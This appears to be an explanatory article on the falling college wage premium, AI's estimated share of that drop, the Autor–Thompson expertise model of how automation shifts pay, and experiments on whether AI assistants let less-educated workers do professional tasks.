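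The figure of 96 is less absurd than it looks, because the calculation records a fall in non-graduates' productivity when a machine takes over their work, even though the workers are as capable as before. Cline and Kaymak also accept that technology may have kept favouring graduates after 2000 while the average graduate became less skilled. Their method can't distinguish this from technology that favoured neither group.

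In 2016, Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand proposed the more dramatic explanation that demand for cognitive tasks began to fall after 2000. Firms needed many skilled people while they were installing computer systems and fewer once the systems were running. As a result, according to Cline and Kaymak's summary, many graduates took jobs that non-graduates used to do. This could depress pay for both groups, so the premium might stay flat even as graduates' prospects got worse. If this explanation were right, underemployment among recent graduates should have risen after 2000, but it has stayed roughly level.

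*The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) starts from the idea that graduates learn to use new technologies faster than other workers. As a technology ages, it becomes standardised and easier to use, and graduates' advantage fades. The premium therefore depends on how quickly new technologies arrive. Using text data on technologies and the skills they require, the researchers found that the pace picked up in the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s.

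When they fed this pattern into their model, the simulated premium rose by 32%, then began to fall in the 2010s. The 32% is the size of the simulated rise, not a share of the actual one. If it applies to the ratio of graduates' pay to other workers' pay, it would take the ratio in the hourly data from 1.51 in 1979 to 1.99, which is higher than the actual 2022 ratio of 1.87. The model also fits the fact that the premium rose first among young workers and mainly in cities.

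NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* provides some direct evidence for the ageing effect. Occupations linked to new technology paid about 9% extra if they first appeared between 2000 and 2018, about 3.5% if they dated from 1980 to 2000, and almost nothing extra if they dated from the 1970s. But these are different occupations, and the older ones may never have paid 9% extra.

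Slower demand is the best-supported of these explanations but the least informative, because it doesn't explain why demand slowed. Hassan and colleagues offer a reason, but their theory makes it harder to blame AI for the recent drop. It implies that AI, as a burst of new technology, should raise the premium at first. AI might be an exception because people can give it instructions in ordinary language, which leaves graduates with less of a head start.

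### The drop since 2022

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín estimate that the log gap between graduates' and other workers' pay fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, a blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen. The gap converts to percentages as follows:

- **2022:** *e*^0.626 = 1.87, so graduates earned about 87% more.
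- **2026:** *e*^0.575 = 1.78, so graduates earned about 78% more.

The college wage premium fell by 5.1 log points, so graduates' pay dropped by about 5% relative to everyone else's. This returned the premium to its mid-1990s level.

After inflation, graduates' hourly pay fell by about 2% over the four years, while other workers' pay rose by about 3.3%. Roughly three-fifths of the drop in the premium therefore came from non-graduates earning more. The College Investor reports that the fall in graduates' real pay is the first over any four-year period in data going back to 1979.

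The drop is also too fast to be a simple continuation of the earlier trend. From their data, Cline and Kaymak projected that the premium would fall from 89% to 76% by 2042, or 13 percentage points in 20 years, if the number of graduates kept growing and technology favoured neither graduates nor other workers. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín find a fall of 9 points in four years.

They conclude that demand for graduates fell relative to demand for other workers, for the first sustained period since their series began in 1914. How far it fell depends heavily on the elasticity. In the supply-and-demand model, the change in demand equals the elasticity times the change in the premium, plus the change in supply. If the relative supply of graduates grew by 4 log points over the four years, an elasticity of 1.62 implies that demand fell by about 4 log points (1.62 × −5.1 + 4), while an elasticity of 5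 implies a fall of more than 21. The claim that this is the first such fall also depends on the model, since Bengali and colleagues find that changes in demand were already lowering the premium from about 2010.

### How much of the drop is due to AI?

To estimate AI's share, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín gave each occupation an AI exposure score between 0 and 1 and checked whether pay grew more slowly in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT came out. By 2026, going from zero to full exposure was associated with about 8% lower pay (a change of −0.086 in log wages).

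Few jobs are at either extreme. The average graduate's job scored 0.473 in 2022, and the average non-graduate's scored 0.302. AI's share of the drop in the premium follows in three steps:

1. The difference in exposure is 0.473 − 0.302 = 0.171.
2. Multiplying by the wage effect gives 0.171 × 0.086 = 0.0147, or about 1.5 log points.
3. Dividing by the total drop gives 0.0147 ÷ 0.051 = 0.29.

The abstract gives 28%, and the small difference is probably due to rounding. The College Investor reports a range of 28% to 32%. If the estimate is right, the premium would have fallen to about 80% instead of 78% without AI.

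Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín call their results "noncausal" because the results show only that pay grew more slowly in exposed occupations, and something other than AI could have slowed it. Technology companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Employers were also short of staff in 2022, when there were about two vacancies for every unemployed person, and the shortage probably raised low-paid workers' pay most. Many of them do physical work that AI can't do, such as cleaning and construction. Their raises would make pay in exposed jobs look weak by comparison, even if AI had no effect.

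The 28% could also be too low. The exposure scores date from 2023, before AI agents could do long office tasks, so they may miss some of the jobs that AI now affects. People who leave exposed occupations may also push down pay in the jobs they move to, which would hide part of the effect.

Two other studies find signs of an AI effect on pay. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares occupations at the 90th and 10th percentiles of AI exposure. Wages in the more exposed occupations fell by 4.9% relative to the others, and starting wages fell by nearly 11%, though the researchers detected no change in employment. Employers can offer new recruits less without cutting existing staff's pay, so average wages may fall further as staff turn over.

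Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, each extra year of schooling now adds 0.55 log points less to pay than it did before ChatGPT, a fall of about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Graduate Premium* (2026). Over a four-year degree, the reduction comes to about 2.2 log points.

Cowen finds the drop interesting but writes on Marginal Revolution, "I do not see AI as driving these changes." He gives no reason, but several facts support his view. The premium stalled long before ChatGPT, most of the recent drop came from raises for non-graduates, and about 70% of the drop remains unexplained even by the researchers' own estimate. These facts don't rule out a smaller role for AI, which most likely added to a decline in demand for graduates that was already under way.

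### Young graduates take longer to find work

Graduates also no longer find jobs faster than people with only a high school diploma, a change that pay figures don't capture. In the Cleveland Fed's *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?* (2025), Cline and Kaymak used government surveys from 1976 to 2025 to study Americans aged 22 to 27. For decades, the unemployment rate in this age group was about 5 percentage points higher for high school graduates than for college graduates. By July 2025, the gap had narrowed to 2.5 points.

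An unemployment rate can rise because more people become unemployed or because they stay unemployed for longer. Cline and Kaymak therefore measured how many people entered and left unemployment each month.

| | 1976–2000 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates entering unemployment | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| High school graduates entering unemployment | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Unemployed college graduates leaving unemployment | 47.0% | 37.1% |
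| Unemployed high school graduates leaving unemployment | 41.2% | 41.5% |

Of these rates, only the share of unemployed graduates who leave unemployment each month changed much. At 47%, the average spell of unemployment lasts about 2.1 months (1 ÷ 0.47). At 37.1%, it lasts about 2.7 months. College graduates are still half as likely as high school graduates to become unemployed.

People can also leave unemployment by giving up the search, but Cline and Kaymak found that the rate of giving up rose in parallel for college and high school graduates, so it can't explain why the two groups converged. The rate at which college graduates found jobs began to fall around 2000 and had dropped to the high school rate by about 2019, three years before ChatGPT. AI therefore can't have caused the long decline, although Kaymak said in the Cleveland Fed's *College Degrees and the Labor Market* (2026) that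 AI may have sped up the decline recently. Cline and Kaymak suspect that colleges kept turning out more graduates after technology had stopped favouring college-educated workers.

InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* agrees that the timing doesn't fit AI as the cause, but puts more weight on changes among young people without degrees, who have become less likely to be in the labour force. People who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed, so this could narrow the unemployment gap. But it can't explain why graduates now take longer to find a job.

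*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees.

### Britain and Australia

The college wage premium has also been shrinking in other countries, and the decline began before generative AI. In Australia, it has been falling since 2010, according to a study of about 25 years of survey data described in Times Higher Education's *Degree wage premium in decline since 2010, finds study* (2026). Australian graduates still earn more than people without degrees, but by a noticeably smaller margin than before.

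In the United Kingdom, the financial return to a degree has declined over several decades but is still substantial, according to *High and Rising Life-Satisfaction Levels Among Those With University Degrees* (Clark, Cotofan and Oswald, 2026). The paper used surveys that followed about 40,000 people from the early 1990s to 2024/25. It also found that the gap in life satisfaction between graduates and non-graduates had grown over the last 25 years. University may not be the cause, because people already heading for a happier life may be more likely to go.

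### The premium and the full return to a degree

Whether college pays for a particular student depends on the premium, but also on what college costs, whether the student finishes, and how much they work in the decades afterward.

The risk of dropping out greatly reduces the pay gain a student can expect from enrolling. Suppose a degree adds $20,000 a year to someone's pay and an unfinished course adds $3,000. At the American six-year completion rate of 61%, the average gain for those who enrol is 0.61 × $20,000 + 0.39 × $3,000, or about $13,400. A student certain to finish can expect the full $20,000, about 50% more.

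When the premium falls, the return on a degree also falls, and by a larger proportion, because the costs stay the same. If non-graduates earn $50,000, a fall in the premium from 87% to 78% cuts a graduate's extra pay from $43,500 to $39,000. That leaves about 10% less extra pay to cover the same tuition and years out of full-time work. American borrowers owe an average of $39,547 in federal student loans, according to The College Investor, and their payments don't fall with the premium. Bengali and colleagues think the overall return has probably declined, because the premium flattened while college costs rose.

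In 2024, 89.8% of Americans aged 25 to 34 with at least a bachelor's degree worked, compared with 81.2% of those with only a high school diploma, according to Michigan Future's *recent college graduates are doing just fine* (2026). The graduates' median earnings were $70,770, 76% more than the $40,270 median for those with only a high school diploma.

The premium also tends to grow with age. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite research that followed American workers to age 60 and found a premium of 27% at age 25 and 60% at age 55. It grew mainly because graduates moved into professional jobs where pay rises more with experience. The premium for someone who enrols today therefore depends largely on what those jobs will pay in the 2040s and 2050s. Today's 55-year-olds started work before most offices had the internet, so their pay is a poor guide to future pay.

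## When AI takes over part of a job, does the pay for it rise or fall?

Pay can rise or fall, depending on which part of the job AI takes over. It tends to fall if AI does the hardest tasks, because more people can do the rest. It tends to rise if AI does the easy tasks, because workers then spend more of their time on things few others can do. American data for 1980 to 2018 fit this pattern, though it explains only a small part of the differences in pay growth between occupations.

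AI exposure scores don't distinguish between these cases because they measure how much of the work AI could do, not how hard that work is. Two occupations could each lose 30% of their tasks to AI, and pay could rise in one and fall in the other.

### Who can do the tasks that remain

Two MIT economists, Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, built a model of this with three assumptions:

1. Expertise works like a ladder. People who can do a hard task can also do every easier one. Some tasks, such as greeting customers or packing light boxes, need no training at all.
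2. Jobs are bundles of tasks, and each worker has to do every task that machines don't. Most professionals file their own travel expenses, for example, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.
3. Machines climb the ladder from the bottom. Once a machine can do a task, no employer needs a person who knows how to do it.

The hardest remaining task decides who can enter a job. Suppose a job has three tasks, and 80% of the workforce could do the first, 50% the second and 20% the third. Only 20% qualify for the job. If software takes over the third task, 50% qualify, and the newcomers push pay down. If software takes over the first task instead, 20% still qualify, but they can now spend all day on harder work, so they produce more and their pay rises.

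In this strict version, removing easy tasks doesn't shrink the pool of qualified people. Employment falls only relative to jobs that have become easier to enter. The pool does shrink if qualifying depends on the average difficulty of the work, which Autor and Thompson measure in their data. A bookkeeper who was quick at routine entries but poor at tracing errors might have kept a job in 1980 and lost it later.

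Lecture slides from MIT (2026) set out the predictions for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks to automation:

| | Machines take over expert tasks | Machines take over inexpert tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Rises | Rises |
| Average expertise of the remaining work | Falls | Rises |
| Number of workers | Rises | Stays the same or falls |
| Pay | Stays the same or falls | Rises |

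Pay can also rise for years and then drop suddenly. In the model, pay in an expert occupation climbs as machines take over its easier tasks. Once they take over the last expert task, anyone can do the job, and pay falls to the level of other unskilled work. Employment jumps at that point, then slowly declines. Every advance in automation raises the economy's total output but makes some workers worse off.

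### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine paperwork in 1980, and computers took over much of it. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which takes training. Inventory clerks lost their more demanding tasks, such as computing prices and compiling stock records, and kept the counting, weighing and shelving.

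| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Inventory clerks started out with higher pay than accounting clerks and ended up earning about a third less.

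Pay and employment moved in opposite directions for both groups of clerks, so the more likely cause is a change in how many people can do the work. If only demand had changed, accounting clerks' pay should have fallen along with their employment, and inventory clerks' pay should have risen as growing warehouses hired more of them.

Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise, if the lowest-paid clerks leave. Autor and Thompson suspect that pay changed partly because different people were doing the work and partly because employers paid the same people differently, but their data aren't precise enough to separate the two.

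### Measuring expertise by the rarity of words

Two occupations are weak evidence, so Autor and Thompson tested the model on 303, covering nearly all American civilian jobs. To measure how much expertise each task required, they started with task descriptions from the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 version of its successor, a government database called O*NET.

The method assumes that people who write job descriptions for the public use technical words only when plain ones won't do. It counts a word as expert if it is rare in general reading and appears mostly in one subject. "Elasticity" qualifies because it appears mostly in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears across many subjects, so it is weak evidence of expertise.

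The word counts come from about 60,000 samples of school and college reading. The scale is logarithmic, so "luminance", which is nearly 1,000 times rarer than "color", scores about 30 points higher. Some words, such as "mop", are rare in print but not technical, so the researchers adjusted the scores using a list of words that ten-year-olds know. They then averaged the word scores in each task, and the task scores in each occupation.

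In 2018, an occupation one standard deviation more expert than another paid about 31 log points (36%) more, up from 16 log points (18%) in 1980. Even among occupations whose workers had similar education, the 2018 gap was about 17 log points, so expertise is more than having a degree. Electricians, for example, score higher on expertise than about three-quarters of the workforce.

The measure has some odd results. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, presumably because dentistry has so many technical terms. Managers score too low because their task descriptions are full of vague phrases like "prepare plans". These errors matter less when researchers follow the same occupation over time, since much of the error stays the same.

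### Pay and employment in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson compared job tasks from 1977 and 2018 using software that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. Proofreaders' work became more expert on average because they lost simple tasks, such as laying the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board, while dispatchers' work became less expert because they lost demanding tasks, such as rerouting telegraph circuits.

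Both predictions held. When an occupation's expertise rose by 0.1 standard deviations over a decade, its pay grew about 1.8 log points more than otherwise expected, and its employment about 5 log points less. A rise of a full standard deviation would correspond to 17.5 log points more pay, or about 19%. Occupations whose list of tasks grew by 10% also had faster growth in both pay and employment.

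These averages are a poor guide to any one job. After accounting for the broad type of occupation and the number of tasks, changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the remaining differences in pay growth.

Something else could have changed both expertise and pay, so the researchers used the fact that computers mainly took over routine tasks, which made up two-thirds of the tasks removed but only a sixth of those added. For each occupation, they calculated how its expertise would change if it lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Later events can't affect this measure because it depends only on what the job was like in 1977. Relative pay fell in the occupations that stood to lose expertise and rose in those that stood to gain it. This helps explain why pay in routine jobs didn't fall consistently even as many of the jobs disappeared.

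The same test gives weaker evidence on employment, because a clear relationship appears only when the researchers leave out four occupations where employment collapsed: telephone operators and the operators of lathes, textile machines and miscellaneous office machines. Autor and Thompson point out that their model assumes every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do, which wasn't true of these four. That is a fair reason to set them aside, but workers can't know in advance whether their job will be one of the exceptions.

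### Which jobs does generative AI make easier to enter?

Generative AI can lower the barrier to a job without taking over any of its tasks, by helping less-trained people do them. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, added this effect to the expertise model and estimated it for 923 American occupations:

1. They had a language model, GPT-5.2, rate the expertise needed for each of 19,265 tasks and estimate how long a typical adult would need to learn it. The typical answer ranged from about a week for the easiest tasks to five years for the hardest.
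2. They had it rate the tasks again for a worker with a capable AI assistant, and pick out the tasks that AI could do almost entirely alone. About a fifth fell into that group.
3. They removed those tasks and averaged the new training times for the rest.
4. They estimated how many more workers would meet the new requirement, using the training that people's current jobs demand as a guide to what they can do.

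Suppose a job has four equally important tasks that take 1, 1, 4 and 12 months to learn, an average of 4.5 months. If AI takes over the 12-month task, the average falls to 2. If it takes over the two 1-month tasks instead, the average rises to 8. But if an AI assistant also cuts the time needed to learn the 12-month task to 4 months, the average falls to 4, and the job is slightly easier to enter than it was at the start.

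With an AI assistant, the share of tasks rated "high expertise" (the second-highest of five levels) falls from 30% to 8%. The average occupation becomes accessible to an additional 11% of the workforce. Access widens most for skilled occupations below the very top. It barely widens for the most expert occupations, because nearly everyone would still be unable to enter them even if they required much less training.

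The share of a job's tasks that AI could do is a poor guide to whether its pay will rise or fall. For both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers, that share is about 30%. AI would do much of the teaching assistants' grading and course preparation, which are among their more expert tasks, and the job would open up to nearly 30% more of the workforce. For the engineers, AI would mostly take over documentation and record-keeping, and almost nobody new would qualify.

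Hosseini and Lichtinger then simulated the effect on pay. The table compares occupations at different points on the pay scale.

| Simulation | Pay at the 90th percentile relative to the median | Median pay relative to the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.08 times | 1.52 times |
| AI only lowers entry barriers | 1.95 times | 1.48 times |
| AI only raises productivity | 2.36 times | 1.65 times |
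| Both | 2.20 times | 1.57 times |

Lower barriers on their own would make pay more equal. Pay would rise in low-wage occupations as people left for better jobs, fall in the middle, and change little at the top. But AI also saves the most time in highly paid work, and in the simulation that effect is larger, so inequality between occupations grows overall. The equalising effect is also gradual, with about 80% of it occurring within nine years in a version of the model where people must retrain before switching.

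These projections rely on ratings by a language model, GPT-5.2, of how useful language models are. Data on how people use Anthropic's AI, Claude, offer modest support. People more often hand over the tasks that GPT-5.2 rated as automatable, and more often ask for explanations on the tasks it rated as becoming easier. But the simulation assumes that anyone able to do a job can enter it, which isn't true of licensed occupations.

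Hosseini and Lichtinger cite early evidence from a 2026 study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job postings in 39 countries after ChatGPT came out. Advertised pay rose where automation made the remaining work require more expertise, but did not rise where the work came to require less. This supports the theory's prediction of rising pay. It doesn't show that pay falls when a job becomes easier, though a fall may take longer to appear.

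### Wider access and high pay pull against each other

Expert work pays well partly because few people can do it, so a tool that lets many more people do it tends to lower the pay. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) acknowledges that pay can fall this way even when the tool makes everyone in the job more productive. So experiments in which AI helps novices catch up with experts don't show that novices will earn what experts earn today.

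The size of the effect depends on demand. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, an occupation's pay relative to other occupations changes as follows:

change in log pay = (1 − 1/σ) × change in log output per worker − (1/σ) × change in log number of workers

Here σ measures how strongly customers respond when an occupation's work gets cheaper. If σ is above 1, they buy so much more that they spend more in total. If it is below 1, they spend less.

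Suppose 100,000 people earn $50 an hour in some profession. AI makes the work easier to learn, and 50,000 people leave jobs that pay $25 an hour to join them. The table shows the new hourly pay if output per worker stays the same and if AI also raises that output by 22%.

| σ | 50% more workers | 50% more workers, each producing 22% more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $46 | $54 |
| 1.5 | $38 | $41 |
| 0.5 | $22 | $18 |

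When σ is 5, the value Hosseini and Lichtinger use, the newcomers gain $21 an hour from easier entry alone and the original workers lose $4. With the rise in productivity, both groups gain. When σ is 1.5, the newcomers still gain a lot, but the original workers lose about $9 an hour even after the rise in productivity. When σ is 0.5, higher productivity lowers pay further because customers don't want much more of the work. Pay would fall below the $25 that newcomers could earn elsewhere, so fewer would come.

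Both pairs of researchers assume that σ is above 1. This assumption is doubtful for some office work, because a company needs only so much bookkeeping. Accounting clerks' combined pay was about $21 million an hour in 1980 and $20 million in 2018, which doesn't suggest strong growth in demand. Autor and Thompson accept that saturated demand is a plausible alternative explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks.

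### New kinds of work

Technology also creates tasks that few people yet know how to do. About 18% of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller. The researchers identified new jobs from the titles that people wrote on census and survey forms in 1940, 1950 and 2011–2023.

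Workers under 30 are the most likely to have new work, and those aged 55 to 64 are the least likely. In the recent data, people with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to have it than high school graduates. Experience of new work also seems to carry over, since people who had it in 1940 were unusually likely to have it again in 1950, sometimes in a different new job.

New work has become less helpful to people without degrees. In 1950, much of it was in production and clerical jobs. Today the largest share is in professional and managerial jobs. The new work open to people without degrees is now more often in health and personal services, where jobs pay less and are less specialised.

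People in new work earn more than similar people in established jobs, but the premium shrinks as others learn the skills. It is four times as large for work that comes from new technology as for work that comes from changing tastes or incomes, such as conference planning. The technology premium also lasts longer, probably because the skills are more specialised and scarcer.

Governments can also create new work. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in some counties to help win the war. By 1950, the share of workers in new jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher there than in similar counties, although there had been no difference in 1940. The effect was small, but the programme was not meant to create new jobs.

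### What the expertise model leaves out

**Employers can rearrange jobs.** The model assumes each job's tasks are fixed and doesn't explain why employers put them together. Suppose AI takes over most of the drafting in a law firm. The firm could keep ten lawyers who each meet clients and check documents, or have one lawyer check everything and hire nine lower-paid people to meet the clients. With the same software, the firm would have ten well-paid jobs in the first case and only one in the second.

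**The effects of earlier software are a limited guide to the effects of AI.** The data end in 2018, when most software still followed explicit rules. Tasks that follow rules were usually the easier part of a job, so automating them tended to raise the level of expertise the job required. AI can also draft, diagnose and write code, which often require expertise, and it can make the remaining tasks easier to learn. So fewer jobs may come to require more expertise, and therefore pay more, in future.

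**AI may take over every task in a job.** Autor and Thompson had to leave typists, bank tellers and postal carriers out of their test of routine tasks because every task in those jobs counted as routine, and removing them all would have left nothing to measure. When machines take over every task in an occupation, it shrinks, as telephone operating did, instead of filling up with less expert workers, as the model predicts when machines take over the hard part. Telephone operators could look for work in other occupations, but if AI could do every task in most of those too, human expertise might lose its market value altogether.

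## Can AI let people without professional degrees do professional work?

AI can already do this for short, self-contained office tasks. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave Argentine adults a business problem. People with little or no higher education who had an AI assistant did better than more educated people without one. The evidence is much weaker for longer and more open-ended work, and for work far from a person's own field.

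Doing a professional's work with AI also doesn't guarantee a professional's pay. Pay depends on how many other people, including people abroad, can do the same work with the same tool, and on whether the work still requires a person.

### Autor's proposal

In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), the economist David Autor argued that AI could undo some of the damage computers did to middle-wage work. In his view, earlier computers mainly sped up the handling of information, while AI can offer something closer to judgement. Its guidance could let people with some training make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors. This would give more people good jobs and make health care, legal help and education cheaper.

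The academic version, *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), describes Autor's thesis as "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

The main example is the nurse practitioner, an American nurse who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do. The number of nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay reached $125,900. AI played no part in this change, though electronic medical records helped. In the 1960s, a group of nurses and doctors saw that primary care doctors were scarce and that nurses could do more. They set up training courses and a certification system, and fought the American Medical Association, the doctors' lobby, to change the rules.

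For AI to do the same in other fields, Autor's argument requires several things:

- **A foundation of training:** Autor imagines an amateur replacing an old fuse box with the help of a YouTube video. The box turns out not to match the one in the video, and the amateur risks a shock or a fire. An electrician could use the same video safely.
- **Practice with the tool:** In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, AI predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the radiologists, but giving radiologists the predictions did not improve their diagnoses. They often overruled the AI when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure.
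- **New qualifications and rules:** Someone has to certify the new workers, and where the work needs a licence, lawmakers have to let them do it.
- **Enough demand:** Autor thinks people want almost limitless health care, education and software. Where they don't, higher productivity means fewer jobs, as it did in farming.
- **Tools that support people:** Companies and governments would have to choose to build and buy AI that advises workers, when they could also use it to replace them.

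Nurse practitioners don't need a medical degree, but they do need a master's degree on top of a nursing qualification, so their example is less encouraging for people without degrees than it first looks. Those requirements probably help keep their pay high, and they also exclude most people from the job.

### Early experiments on novices and experts

Autor's optimism draws on early experiments in which AI helped weaker workers most. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and the quality of their writing rose by about 0.45 standard deviations. The weakest writers improved most, and with ChatGPT they wrote about as well as the median writer without it.

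Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. With it, the agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30–34%, and the most experienced hardly at all. New agents with the tool performed as well after three months as agents without it did after ten.

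Cruces and colleagues describe similar results from two other groups of workers. Among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, AI improved performance by about 43% for the weaker half and about 17% for the stronger half. In three trials covering 4,867 software developers, an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers.

All these studies compared people who already had the same kind of job. A below-average management consultant has usually gone to a good university and passed several rounds of interviews, so helping one catch up with colleagues is quite different from helping a receptionist do a consultant's work.

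### Does AI narrow the gap between education levels?

The Argentine trial tested this more directly and used a stronger model, GPT-4.1. In late 2025, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 people aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further course, while the more educated group had completed more than half of one.

Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to work out the cause from a report containing text, a chart and a table, and write back with a solution. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that already had the report. The table shows average scores, in standard deviations above the average of the less educated group without AI.

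| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 |

AI closed three-quarters of the gap, and the rest was small enough to be due to chance. So the narrowing found in the early experiments has held with a newer model, and between people with different levels of education as well as between people in the same job.

The gap between the more and less educated groups partly returned when the researchers took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the problem from memory. The more educated group scored 0.20 standard deviations higher among people who had used AI and 0.30 higher among those who had not, so the less educated group had kept a little of what it gained.

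The chat logs fit Autor's proposal less well. Nearly two-thirds of the people who used the assistant pasted its text whole into their answers. Among those who asked it for a lot of help, people who spent little time on the task scored as well as people who spent longer, but only those who spent longer did much better on the questions afterwards. If someone can get a high score by copying the AI's answer, an employer may wonder what that person adds.

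### Where the gap stays or widens

AI seems to help less when the work is further from what a person already knows. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested this at IG, a British financial technology company, by asking three groups of employees to plan and then write an article for the company's website. According to Fortune (2026), web analysts did this regularly, marketing specialists did related work, and data scientists and software developers did neither.

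AI closed more of the gap for the marketers than for the technologists, and it helped more with planning the article than with writing it. This supports Autor's condition that people need a foundation to build on. It also suggests that AI will more easily help a nurse than a shop assistant do some of a doctor's work.

AI can even make weaker workers worse off when nobody has defined the task for them. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report a five-month experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, some of whom received an AI business adviser built on GPT-4. They found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

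In the published study, both groups of owners seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose to act on different parts of it. This doesn't fit well with the suggestion in Schaal (2025), *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, that the struggling owners may have asked about harder problems. Choosing well among plausible suggestions is a large part of what professionals do, and the adviser didn't supply that judgment.

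A 2026 study of more than 160,000 software developers by Daniotti and co-authors, cited by Cruces and colleagues, found that experienced developers gained from AI while early-career developers gained little. That conflicts with the trials in which less experienced developers gained most. One possible reason is that experimenters give everyone the tool, whereas in ordinary work people have to decide when to use it and whether to trust the result.

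*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals using AI and found such differences. Experts more often broke the work into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often handed the work to the AI, copied the result and checked it only superficially. With 20 people, this is only suggestive, but it fits the Kenyan result.

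AI can also narrow the performance gap between workers by making the best ones worse. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a four-week trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024, with 5,940 customer service agents who had less than a year in the job. An AI assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Average customer ratings rose slightly, and the weakest agents gained most, but AI made no difference overall to whether problems stayed solved. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back within three days with the same problem. These agents were handling several chats at once, and the tool seems to have disrupted their routine.

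### Why equal output need not mean equal pay

Suppose a law firm charges $200 to review a contract and pays a lawyer $100 for the hour the review takes. Suppose also that AI lets a paralegal who earns $35 an hour do an equally good review in the same time.

The paralegal now produces as much as the lawyer, but the firm only has to pay enough to stop the paralegal from leaving. If thousands of other people could do the job with the same software, that wage may be little more than $35. The firm keeps most of the saving at first, and clients get it once rival firms cut their prices. The paralegal gets a large raise only if people who can do the work are still scarce. If the law requires a lawyer to approve each review, some of the saving will go to lawyers.

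As in the expertise model, letting more people do a job holds down its pay, and this limits what Autor's proposal can achieve. The proposal could still raise pay for middle-income workers, who earn much less than lawyers, but they are unlikely to earn what lawyers earn now.

Some people could gain without changing jobs, because pay in low-wage work tends to rise when others leave it. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that if workers must retrain to switch occupations, lower entry barriers alone would eventually reduce pay inequality between occupations by about 9%.

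There is some evidence that pay has fallen in online freelancing. Schaal cites a study by Hui and colleagues, which found that freelancers on Upwork in the most affected occupations received about 2% fewer orders and earned about 5% less after ChatGPT came out. The effect was larger for more skilled freelancers. This fits the idea that AI reduces the value of being better than others, though customers may also have started using ChatGPT themselves.

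### Exposed neighbourhoods in Beijing

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, used about 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They estimated how exposed each neighbourhood's jobs were to AI, then compared advertised pay before and after ChatGPT's release. If one neighbourhood was one standard deviation more exposed than another in 2018, its advertised pay fell by about 14% relative to the other's in 2023 and 2024. The gap was larger in 2023 and no longer clearly different from zero in 2024.

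They found that more exposure went with higher pay in neighbourhoods where employers asked for little education. This advantage shrank as education requirements rose. They estimated that it disappeared about 0.6 standard deviations above the average requirement, and that beyond that point more exposure went with lower pay.

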